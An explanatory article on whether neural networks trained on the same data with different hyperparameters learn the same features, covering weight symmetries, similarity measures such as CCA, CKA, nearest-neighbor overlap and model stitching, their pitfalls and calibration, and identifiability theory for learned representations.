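# Do networks trained on the same data with different hyperparameters learn the same features?

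## What it means for two trained networks to have the same features

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and training adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curved edge in a picture, that a network encodes in its internal activity. Suppose two engineers train the same architecture on the same pictures, one with a learning rate of 0.1 and the other with 0.01, and both stop when the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) reaches about the same value. The two networks are interchangeable for most practical purposes, but their similar losses don't show whether they contain the same features.

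There is weak evidence both for and against the idea that changing the learning rate changes the features a network learns. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) plots what each hidden unit computes in a small single-input network. At higher learning rates, the active units form a simpler set and the fitted curve has fewer kinks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, found that most of the difference between learning rates vanished when they compared runs at equal loss instead of equal training time. However, they measured how the training signal spreads over weights and examples, which is not a direct measure of features.

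### What the hyperparameters do

A hyperparameter is a choice made before training, such as the learning rate. A setting is a complete set of hyperparameter choices, and a run is the training of one network under one setting. Each run also has a seed, a number that determines its random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data.

At every step, training computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the other way. The learning rate scales that move. The schedule changes the learning rate during training, often with a short warm-up and then a long decline. Google's *Learning rate*, a page of tuning advice, recommends a linear or cosine-shaped decline by default, because different rates work best at different times. The batch size is the number of examples used to compute each gradient. Small batches give noisier gradients, and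 many of them may contain no examples of a rare pattern.

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Zhang and colleagues write a common family of rules as

Δθᵢ = −η · mᵢ / (vᵢ + ε)ᵖ

where η is the learning rate, mᵢ a running average of the gradient for weight i, vᵢ a running average of its square, and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. With p = 0 the rule is close to plain gradient descent with momentum. With p = 1/2 it is close to Adam, the usual choice for language models. Raising η lengthens every weight's step by the same factor, whereas raising p changes the steps relative to one another, in favor of weights whose gradients are usually small. So it would not be surprising if the optimizer mattered more for features than the learning rate does.

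Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at each step, which penalizes solutions that need large weights. Width is the number of units in a layer. Unlike the other hyperparameters listed, changing width changes the network itself, so a strict unit-for-unit comparison is impossible.

The *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) gives the hyperparameters that a Hugging Face team used to train a language model with 3 billion parameters: AdamW (Adam with a separate weight decay term), weight decay of 0.1, a peak learning rate of 0.0002, and batches of 2.36 million tokens. The learning rate warmed up, stayed flat for a long stretch, and then decayed. Other optimizers had reached a lower loss in small trials, but the team rejected them because they tended to diverge at full size. Any effect this choice had on the model's features was a side effect.

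### Representations, features and directions

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's representation as the matrix of its activations on a set of inputs. The matrix has one row for each of the N inputs and one column for each of the layer's D units.

A feature is a number one can compute from the input, and in practice it usually corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of a layer's units. Both definitions come from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. Its best-known example is a family of curve detectors, units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. For each of these features, the direction is a single unit. Other units respond to several different things, including one that responds to cat faces,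 the fronts of cars and cat legs. The network also spreads its car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs, so examining one unit at a time would reveal only part of that feature.

### Why nobody compares the weights directly

The obvious way to compare two networks is to line up their weights and subtract. A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show why this fails. The units here are ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero:

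f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x) + 5·ReLU(−x)

Suppose a network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and no biases has incoming weights (2, −1) and outgoing weights (3, 5). Swapping the two units, each with its own weights, gives (−1, 2) and (5, 3). All four entries change, but the output f(x) is the same for every x because it sums the same two terms in the other order. Averaging the weights of the two networks does change the output. The average has incoming weights (0.5, 0.5) and outgoing weights (4, 4). It returns 4 at x = 1, where both originals return 6, and 0 at x = −1, where they return 5.

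This is permutation symmetry, one of several symmetries that Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. A layer of n units has n! orderings, and the counts multiply across layers, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) explains. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Since the starting weights are random, nothing steers two seeds toward the same ordering. ReLU units also have a scaling symmetry, which means that multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

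### Levels of agreement

"The same features" can therefore mean several things, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from people testing different meanings. The table lists these meanings roughly from weak to strong.

| Level | Two networks agree when | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | they give the same answers to the same inputs | everything inside |
| Linearly readable information | weighted sums of units recover the same properties from either layer | how far apart the inputs lie |
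| Distances among inputs | any two inputs lie equally far apart in both layers | which unit or direction carries what |
| Directions or units | each one has a counterpart that responds to the same inputs | how later layers use it |
| Circuit | the same features connect to each other in the same way | the order of the units |

The middle three levels can be defined exactly, using the transformations in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues. Two representations are linearly equivalent if an invertible linear map turns one into the other. Any weighted sum of units in the first then equals some weighted sum of units in the second. If the map is only a rotation or reflection, it also preserves distances, and if it only reorders the units, each unit in one representation has an identical counterpart in the other. Every reordering is a special case of a rotation or reflection, and every rotation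 or reflection is an invertible linear map, so two representations that pass a stricter test also pass the looser ones.

Having the same outputs does not fit neatly on the ladder, because networks that compute the same function can differ in which inputs their hidden layers place close together. For example, the two-unit network computes the same function if its first unit's incoming weight is changed from 2 to 0.5 and its outgoing weight from 3 to 12. In the original hidden layer, the input 1 is nearer to −1 than to 3 (distances of about 2.2 and 4), but after the rescaling it is nearer to 3 (distances of about 1.1 and 1). Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) prove much more general results of this kind in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. Networks with one hidden layer and more units than necessary can compute exactly the same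 function while their patterns of similarity among inputs are almost uncorrelated. Networks that compute different functions can also have very similar patterns.

Even tests in the same row of the table can give different results. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, call one test stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. By this definition, some tests are neither stronger nor weaker than each other. For example, two networks can have the same nearest neighbors for each input but different shortest trees linking all the inputs, or the same shortest tree but different nearest neighbors.

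Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image networks from identical starting weights on handwritten digits. One network trained on the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, the other trained on them in the opposite order, and then both trained on the same mixture of all ten. In 16 of 20 pairs, the accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, with both at 97% or better. The two networks in these pairs still gave different answers on about 3% of test images, so equal accuracy is a weaker condition than even the first row of the table.

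Mutlu also trained fresh linear classifiers on one layer of each network. Their accuracies differed by 0.09 points on average with 500 labeled examples per digit and by 0.58 with 50, so both layers contained the information, but it was slightly easier to extract from one. The distances among inputs agreed less well. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two layers are in their pattern of similarities among inputs, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The matched pairs fell short of 1 by 0.139 on average. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the shortfall was 0.190 after 50,000 updates on the shared data. The pairs differed only in the order of their tasks and not in any hyperparameter, so these results are evidence about the levels but not about the effect of learning rates.

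Two networks can also produce the same outputs with different circuits. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built transformers by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list and others count duplicates, and all the variants they generated from these reach at least 96% accuracy. Trained language models can differ in this way too. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium use the same circuit to work out that Mary receives the drink in a sentence where she and John go to a store and John hands over a drink. The Pythia models, another family, share a different circuit across all their sizes, but the two families differ in far more than hyperparameters.

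### Two kinds of similarity

A shortfall of 0.139 is hard to interpret without knowing what two networks with the same history but different seeds would score. Studies of hyperparameters face the same problem. Within-setting similarity is how alike runs are when they differ only in seed, and between-setting similarity is how alike they are when their settings differ.

Suppose a run at a learning rate of 0.1 and a run at 0.01 score 0.80 on some similarity measure. If two runs at 0.1 also score 0.80 with each other, and so do two at 0.01, the learning rate has no effect that this measure can detect. If the same-rate pairs score 0.95, the effect is large. The between-setting score alone can't show which is the case. Each setting also needs its own baseline from pairs of runs at that setting, because runs at 0.01 may not be as consistent with each other as runs at 0.1.

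The baseline can be well below perfect agreement. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that training is highly sensitive to its initial conditions. Its experiments disturb a network during training and measure how much the finished network differs from an undisturbed copy. For image classifiers, the results were similar when weight decay was added or the warm-up was made ten times longer.

The word "converge" often causes confusion because it can mean either that runs with different settings learn the same features or that a particular setting makes its own runs more alike. The second can be true without the first. For example, strong weight decay might lead all runs to nearly the same solution, and that solution might be unlike any that training without weight decay produces.

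### The universality hypothesis

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) first asked whether networks that differ only in their random initialization learn the same features. They trained four copies of an AlexNet-style image classifier, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%, and matched each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. Some features reliably had near-perfect counterparts, but others did not. In the first layer, 17% of units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

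Those figures probably overstate the disagreement, since a feature without a matching unit may still be spread across several units. For example, four units in the first network and three in the second all responded to green objects. In the first two layers, a weighted sum of a few units in one network could often predict a unit in the other. The same method worked poorly in the deeper layers, for reasons Li and colleagues could not fully explain, so the 92% could mean that the networks learned different features or that the matching method was weak.

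All four networks shared one hyperparameter setting, so the study provides only a within-setting baseline. Li and colleagues suggested that future work test whether particular optimizers or forms of regularization, such as weight decay, make networks converge more or less, meaning whether runs that share a setting end up more or less alike.

Five years later Olah and colleagues stated the strong version, now known as the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had found curve detectors in four well-known image architectures, along with units that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture. They called this evidence anecdotal and said they did not know whether such simple visual features were typical. They also warned that correlation studies like that of Li and colleagues can mistake different features for the same one, since a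 fur detector and a detector for a dog's body will fire on many of the same pictures.

Whether networks learn the same features affects how much interpretability work can be reused. Studying a network's features and circuits is slow; Olah and colleagues describe thousands of hours spent on individual neurons. Yet developers routinely retrain their models with a new schedule or a wider layer. If features carry over, researchers need to do little more than check the old explanation, and they can study a small model in place of a large one, as Sun and Toneva propose for the Pythia models on the John-and-Mary task. If features do not carry over, an explanation of one run may be wrong for the next, and a direction that tracked some property in the old network may track something else in the new one. Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features" if universality holds in its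 strongest form. If it mostly fails, they expected researchers to focus on a handful of important models and hope that those stop changing every year.

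## How the similarity of two networks is measured

Most similarity measures compare two matrices, X and Y, which contain one layer's representations from each network when both are run on the same inputs. The measures differ in their invariances, which are the changes to a matrix that don't affect the score. For example, a measure that is invariant to rotation gives the same score if X is rotated. The choice of measure therefore determines which level of agreement is tested.

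### Three small networks

Suppose network A has a layer of two units. Over four inputs, the first unit's activations are (1, 1, −1, −1) and the second's are (1, −1, 1, −1). On a graph with one axis per unit, the four inputs are the corners of a square.

Network B is A with the first unit tripled, which stretches the square into a rectangle. Network C is A rotated by 45 degrees, so its units are (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41) and (0, −1.41, 1.41, 0). Adjusting the next layer's incoming weights could undo either change exactly, so all three layers carry the same information.

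### Matching units one to one

The strictest approach looks for a counterpart in one network to each unit in the other. Li and colleagues paired units by correlation in two ways. Semi-matching pairs each unit with the one it correlates with most, so several units may share a partner. One-to-one matching gives each unit exactly one partner and maximizes the sum of the correlations.

Comparing semi-matching with one-to-one matching can show when two networks use different numbers of units for the same feature. If one network uses six units to represent faces and the other uses five, semi-matching gives all six a good partner, while one-to-one matching leaves the sixth with a nearly unrelated unit. Li and colleagues also tried mutual information, which can detect nonlinear relationships that correlation misses. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same, so their results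 probably did not depend on using correlation.

Correlation doesn't depend on a unit's scale, so A and B match perfectly. In C, each unit correlates at only 0.71 (or −0.71) with each of A's. That counts as a real difference only if single units matter. There is some reason to think they do in a ReLU network, since the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. Researchers match attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words) and the features found by sparse autoencoders (second networks that rewrite activations as a few active features) in a similar way.

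Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, matched groups of units instead. Two groups match if every unit in each is a weighted sum of the units in the other, within some tolerance. Their algorithm starts with all the units, removes any that can't be approximated this way from the other network's remaining units, and repeats until it can remove no more. A second algorithm searches the remaining units for the smallest matching groups. For A and B these are single units, and for A and C the smallest group is the whole layer.

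Wang and colleagues compared real networks that differed only in their starting weights and found little match in almost all convolutional layers. Their test is demanding because a unit counts only if the other network reproduces nearly all of its activity. Two layers could therefore share their main directions of activity and still fail.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives up on units altogether. It finds a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible:

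ρ₁ = max over w, v of corr(Xw, Yv)

CCA then finds the next most correlated pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones from its own layer, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. The usual score is the mean of the correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, and so on. Applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change the score, because the weights w and v can be changed to compensate. CCA therefore measures how close two layers are to being linearly equivalent, and every canonical correlation between A and B, or between A and C, is 1.

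The plain mean gives a direction with almost no activity as much weight as the main one. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem by first using a singular value decomposition to rank each layer's directions by how much of the variance they explain. It then runs CCA on only the top directions that together explain 99% of the variance. Discarding the rest is reasonable because, in one 512-unit layer of an image classifier, the 25 most important directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer.

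A fixed cutoff can remove a direction without changing the score, though. In network B, the first unit carries 90% of the variance, so SVCCA keeps both directions. If B had multiplied that unit by 10 instead of 3, the unit would carry 99.01%, and SVCCA would drop the other direction but still give a score of 1.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the cutoff with weights. They had noticed that many canonical correlations between a layer and its final state kept changing long after the network's performance had settled, and they took those directions to be noise. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is

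Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|

where hᵢ is the i-th canonical direction's activity over the inputs, zⱼ is the activity of unit j in the first layer, and the weights αᵢ sum to 1. Directions that account for more of the layer's activity count for more. In a synthetic test with known shared structure, the plain mean underestimated the similarity badly as the number of noise dimensions grew. SVCCA did better, and the weighted mean held up best.

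The weighting makes the score less invariant. The weights come from only one of the two layers, so swapping the layers can change the score. They are also sums over individual units, so even a rotation can change it.

### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compared inputs instead of units. For each layer, one makes a table of how similar every pair of inputs is, using the inner product of their activations. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, treating each as one long list of numbers. If X and Y are centered, so that each unit's mean is zero, this reduces to

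CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

For A and B, YᵀX has 12 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 144 + 16 = 160. XᵀX has 4 and 4 on its diagonal, so its norm is 5.66. YᵀY has 36 and 4, so its norm is 36.2. CKA is therefore 160 / (5.66 × 36.2), or about 0.78. For A and C, CKA is exactly 1 because a rotation doesn't change inner products.

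CKA is invariant to rotations, reflections and uniform scaling of the whole layer, but not to stretching one direction relative to another. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because gradient descent is also sensitive to such stretching, and in simple cases learns the high-variance directions first. They also found that networks with different starting weights develop similar large principal components (the directions of greatest variance), which suggests that the relative scale of directions is a real and repeatable property of a trained layer.

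CKA is closely related to CCA. Both add up the squared overlaps between the two layers' principal components, but CKA weights each overlap by the variance of the components involved. This makes CKA insensitive to low-variance directions, whether they contain noise or something important. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) adjusted artificial data directly to maximize various scores, and found that CKA could be high while many of the lower-variance components were missing.

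### Nearest-neighbor overlap

A looser comparison uses only which inputs lie close together. For each input i, let N(i) be its k nearest other inputs in one network and M(i) its k nearest in the other. The overlap is

(1/n) · Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out, a nearest-neighbor similarity score depends on which inputs are neighbors, not on how far apart they are. Rotating or uniformly scaling a network's representations doesn't change the score, and neither does moving two well-separated clusters further apart.

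With k = 2, the overlap between A and B is 1, because each corner's two nearest neighbors in B are still the adjacent corners, even though one of them is now three times as far away. With k = 1, the overlap depends on how ties are broken, because in A the two adjacent corners are equally close. Shi and colleagues include a fixed tie-breaking rule in their definition.

Nearest-neighbor overlap is easier to interpret than CKA. With k = 10, a score of 0.16 means that the networks share an average of 1.6 of every ten neighbors. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which popularized the measure, reported a maximum of 0.16 in one comparison and left open whether this was strong alignment plus noise or weak alignment with much left to explain.

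### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, freeze two trained networks, cut each at some layer, and connect the early layers of one to the late layers of the other through a small trainable layer. They then train only that connecting layer on the original task. The stitching penalty is

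min over s of L(late layers of A ∘ s ∘ early layers of B) − L(A)

where s is the connecting layer and L is the loss or error rate, which they estimate on test data.

The maps allowed for s determine which differences between networks the measure ignores. Any linear map can shrink B's tripled unit or rotate C back, so both stitch into A with no penalty, but if s can only reorder units, neither B nor C fits exactly. A connecting layer that is too flexible would learn the task itself, so Bansal and colleagues also stitched in untrained networks as a control. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, as expected if the connecting layer was not learning the task.

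Stitching has some advantages over CKA. A penalty of 3 percentage points of accuracy is easier to understand than the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and 0.9. Adding 1,000 random units to a layer lowers its CKA with the original layer but need not raise the stitching penalty, because the connecting layer can give those units zero weight. The penalty can also depend on which network supplies the early layers, so stitching can show that one network's early layers are better than another's. The two measures can disagree sharply. For networks that differed only in their starting weights, Bansal and colleagues found stitching penalties of at most 3%, while CKA varied across architectures and tasks and was sometimes 0.

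However, a low penalty is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) fed the output of a late layer in one small image network into a much earlier layer of another and still got high accuracy. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that, within a single network, stitching often rated another layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself.

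The proposed explanation is that training the connection on the task rewards any activations that produce the right answers, including ones that would never normally occur in the receiving network. Direct matching addresses this by fitting the connection to reproduce the receiving layer's usual activations and only then testing performance.

### The same three networks under each measure

| Measure | Unaffected by | A and B | A and C |
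|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching (mean correlation) | reordering units, rescaling each unit | 1 | 0.71 |
| CCA (mean correlation) | any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.78 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap, k = 2 | anything that keeps the same neighbors | 1 | 1 |
| Stitching with a linear layer (penalty) | any invertible linear map | 0 | 0 |

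Whether two networks are "the same" depends on the measure, and so does any claim about the effect of a hyperparameter. If a higher learning rate made a network amplify one feature without adding or removing any, CKA would fall and CCA would not change. Two papers could then study the same networks and disagree about whether the learning rate changes the representation, because one used only CKA and the other only CCA, and both would be right by their own measure.

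### CCA fails when units outnumber inputs

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure invariant to invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many independent units as there are inputs. In the four-input example, centering leaves only three independent patterns of activity. If each layer has three independent units, linear combinations of those units can produce every possible pattern, so every canonical correlation is 1 no matter what the units respond to.

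Some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has images, so CCA can find strong correlations by fitting noise. This can still happen when there are slightly more inputs than units.

To test the measures on real networks, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different starting weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer, they checked whether the layer that a measure rated most similar in another copy was the one at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, compared with 15.1% for the better of two versions of SVCCA, 11.1% for PWCCA and 1.4% for mean CCA.

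This is good evidence that CKA can find corresponding layers, but weaker evidence that its similarity scores are accurate, because a measure can rank layers correctly even when its scores are far off. The gap between measures also depends on the architecture. In transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every measure did reasonably well.

### CKA can move without the network's behavior changing

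Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens to CKA when some of the inputs shift together. Suppose a share r of the inputs, at most half, stay put while all the others move a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original layer and the shifted one approaches

r/(1 − r) · (squared length of the mean of the inputs that stay) / (mean squared length of all inputs) · √D

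where D estimates how many dimensions the layer effectively uses.

Network B is an example, made by moving the two left-hand corners of A's square 4 units further left and centering again. If the corners kept moving left, CKA would fall from 0.78 toward 0.71. On real data the drop can be far larger. The theorem also covers a single outlier, for which the first factor is roughly one divided by the number of inputs. One input out of 10,000 can therefore bring CKA close to zero if it moves far enough.

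Davari and colleagues shifted some of the last hidden layer's activations in a trained CIFAR-10 classifier, in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted activations quickly dropped to 0, although a single linear classifier could still classify both sets with over 90% accuracy.

They then retrained the network to change the CKA between its layers while keeping its outputs. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when all the layers were made to have high CKA with one another, and to 85.4% when they were made to have low CKA. They also made the grid of layer-by-layer scores look like a Christmas tree. When they altered wide networks so that their grids looked like a narrow network's, accuracy changed by no more than 0.6 points.

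CKA can also be misleadingly high. The early layers of a normally trained network had high CKA with the early layers of both an untrained network and a network trained on random labels, even though their filters looked completely different.

I think CKA's sensitivity to these manipulations should somewhat worry someone comparing hyperparameters. Most of the manipulations were deliberate, and Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter them. They are most concerned about models whose training procedures are unknown or uncontrolled, unlike those in a careful sweep. But dominant directions also arise naturally. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found long runs of layers in large networks where one principal component explained most of the variance. When both networks have such a component, CKA mostly reflects whether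 the two line up. Recomputing CKA without the top component, and without the few most extreme inputs, is a worthwhile check on the conclusion.

### Scores that are high by chance

Unrelated layers usually score above zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that for layers of independent random units, the expected CKA grows roughly as d/n, where d is the number of units and n the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, that is about 0.01 for 100 units and about 0.1 for 1,000. Measured similarity could therefore rise with width even if the networks had nothing in common. For nearest-neighbor overlap, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbors. This is about 0.01 for 10 neighbors among 1,024 inputs and does not depend on width.

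CKA is biased partly because its similarity tables include each input's similarity to itself, which is always large. Nguyen and colleagues used an alternative estimator that sets those entries to zero and corrects for the remaining bias. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), a test with deliberately mismatched inputs gave a corrected CKA of at most 0.00054, close to the expected value of zero. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends the correction and such control tests, particularly for data with many more units than inputs.

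A second source of inflation is comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another and reporting only the best score. Deeper networks have more layer pairs, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance. Gröger and colleagues bound the expected increase by a multiple of √(log M), where M is the number of layer pairs.

### Calibration against shuffled inputs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a procedure that works for any measure:

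1. Compute the score s with the inputs correctly paired, so that row 1 of X and row 1 of Y come from the same picture.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y and compute the score again. Each layer keeps its width, its variance and its outliers, but the activations for one picture now sit opposite those for another.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times. Gröger and colleagues used 200.
4. Sort all 201 scores, including the real one, and take the 191st as the threshold t. About 5% of the scores lie above it.
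5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s, add 1, and divide by 201. This is the p-value.
6. If s is below t, set the calibrated score to 0. Otherwise it is (s − t)/(1 − t), for a measure whose maximum is 1.

For example, a raw CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20 after calibration. If the reported score is the best over many layer pairs, the calibration must repeat the whole search for every shuffle, using the same shuffled order for all layers of the second network. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the best score still leaves the result somewhat inflated.

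The toy networks fail this test. Of the 24 possible orderings of C's four inputs, 8 give a CKA of 1 with A and the other 16 give 0.5. A random ordering therefore gives a perfect score a third of the time, so four inputs are too few to show that two networks are alike, though they are enough to illustrate a measure.

Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as frames from the same video, the shuffling has to account for the groups. Calibration can change conclusions, as it did for some well-known claims about released models, but it only tests whether two layers are more alike than unrelated ones. Two networks trained on the same data will nearly always pass that test. For comparing hyperparameters, the more useful baseline is still the similarity between networks trained with the same hyperparameters.

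### Designing a comparison of hyperparameters

For example, five seeds at each of two learning rates give 10 pairs of runs within each rate and 25 pairs between the rates, and the similarity of the two kinds of pairs can be compared.

Morcos and colleagues used this design to compare networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on random ones. In later layers, the correct-label networks had much in common with each other, but the random-label networks were no more similar to each other than to the correct-label networks. The between-group score alone would have wrongly suggested that each group had its own kind of solution.

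One run per setting doesn't show how much networks differ when only the seed changes. Nguyen and colleagues found that the dominant components in their large networks differed from run to run, so a single wide network and a single narrow one could look different for reasons unrelated to width. Two runs per setting are still too few. One way to test a difference between settings is to reassign the runs to the two settings at random and count how often the gap between settings is at least as large as the real one. Four runs split into two pairs in only 3 ways, so the p-value can't go below 1/3. Ten runs split into two groups of five in 126 ways, which allows a p-value of about 0.008. The 45 pairs among those ten runs are not independent observations, since each run appears in nine of them.

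The runs should also have reached a similar loss. Otherwise one network may be less fully trained than the other, and an apparent effect of the learning rate may only reflect training speed. Matching the loss does not fully solve this, because Morcos and colleagues saw representations continue to change after performance had leveled off. Stopping one run early to match another also cuts its schedule short. It is safer to report the comparison both at equal loss and at the end of training.

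Networks should be compared on inputs they did not train on. Morcos and colleagues found that the output layers of networks trained on random labels were almost identical on training images, because all had memorized the same answers, but that this agreement disappeared on test images. There should be many more inputs than units, and every pair of networks should be compared on the same inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that a trend in nearest-neighbor overlap on 1,024 inputs weakened on larger sets. When the networks differ in width, it helps to compare equal numbers of units, as Morcos and colleagues did by sampling 128 filters from each network.

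No single measure is good enough to use alone. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes tests of whether similarity scores track differences in behavior, and no measure was consistently best. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) includes one such test, based on language models. In these models, depth strongly affects what a linear classifier can extract from a layer, but the seed has little effect. CKA tracked these differences better than PWCCA. Using measures with different invariances also helps to explain a result. High CCA with low CKA suggests rescaled features, as in network B, while high CKA with poor unit matching suggests a rotation, as in network C.

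Activations alone do not show which features a network uses. A feature may match perfectly across two runs and have no effect on the output of either, and a large difference may lie in directions that do not affect later layers. Ablation tests for this by setting a unit or direction to zero and measuring how much performance drops. If two runs share a feature, removing it should cause similar errors in both. Morcos and colleagues used ablation as an independent check on 200 networks trained with several learning rates. The groups of networks they found with CCA were almost the same as those they found by deleting filters and measuring the drop in performance.

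## What theory says about when representations must agree

If two networks give exactly the same output probabilities for every input, then under a fairly mild condition their last hidden layers are linearly equivalent. This holds whatever learning rate or optimizer produced them, because the proof uses only the outputs. But real runs never match exactly, and the guarantee is much weaker when the outputs are merely close.

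### Equal outputs imply linear equivalence

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models whose output probabilities have the form

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. The network turns each input x into a vector f(x) of M numbers, and it also has a vector g(y) of M numbers for each output. In an image classifier, f(x) is the last hidden layer and g(y) holds the output weights for class y. In a language model such as GPT-2, x is the text so far and y is the next token (a word or part of a word). The family also includes BERT and some image models that learn without labels.

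The theorem needs a diversity condition, which ensures that the outputs are varied enough to determine all M numbers in f(x). Choose a reference output y₀ and M others. The M difference vectors g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) must be linearly independent, and the same must hold in the other model. This requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. The proof is short:

1. Take two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), with the same probabilities. For every input, they also have the same ratios p(yᵢ | x) / p(y₀ | x).
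2. In each ratio the denominators cancel. Taking logarithms gives (g(yᵢ) − g(y₀))·f(x) = (g′(yᵢ) − g′(y₀))·f′(x).
3. There are M such equations. With the difference vectors as the columns of matrices L and L′, they become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. The diversity condition makes L and L′ invertible, so f(x) = A f′(x) with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. The matrix A is invertible and contains only output weights, so it is the same for every input.

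For example, suppose M = 2 and there are three outputs. One model has output vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other has (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). If an input's log ratios to the reference output are 2 and 1, the first model must represent it as (2, 1) and the second as (1, 0). Both models must represent an input with log ratios 0 and 1 as (0, 1). The two inputs are therefore 2 apart in the first model and about 1.4 apart in the second, even though the models make identical predictions.

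The theorem therefore fixes what is linearly readable, but not distances or individual directions, and it covers only the last hidden layer.

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that a classifier at its optimum recovers the true factors behind the data, up to a linear map, if those factors cluster by class in a particular way on a sphere. Two such runs would agree because both had found the same factors. This conclusion is much stronger than Roeder and colleagues' result, but it needs strong assumptions about the data, whereas theirs needs none about where the data came from.

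### When there are too few outputs

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so language models like it can easily satisfy the diversity condition. An image classifier with ten classes and 512 units in its last hidden layer can't, because it has at most 9 independent difference vectors and the theorem requires 512.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) show in *All or None* what still holds without the condition. Only the part of f(x) that contributes to the inner products with the difference vectors affects the output probabilities. They prove that two models have the same output probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map relates these effective parts and a matching map relates the output vectors. The rest of f(x) can differ arbitrarily. In the ten-class example, the guarantee covers at most 9 of the layer's 512 dimensions. Many experiments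 on representational similarity use ten-class image sets such as CIFAR-10, so the theory guarantees little about the networks they compare.

However, this version of the theorem allows the two models to have different values of M, so it applies even when one network is wider than the other. If their outputs are equal, their effective parts have the same number of dimensions no matter how many units each layer has.

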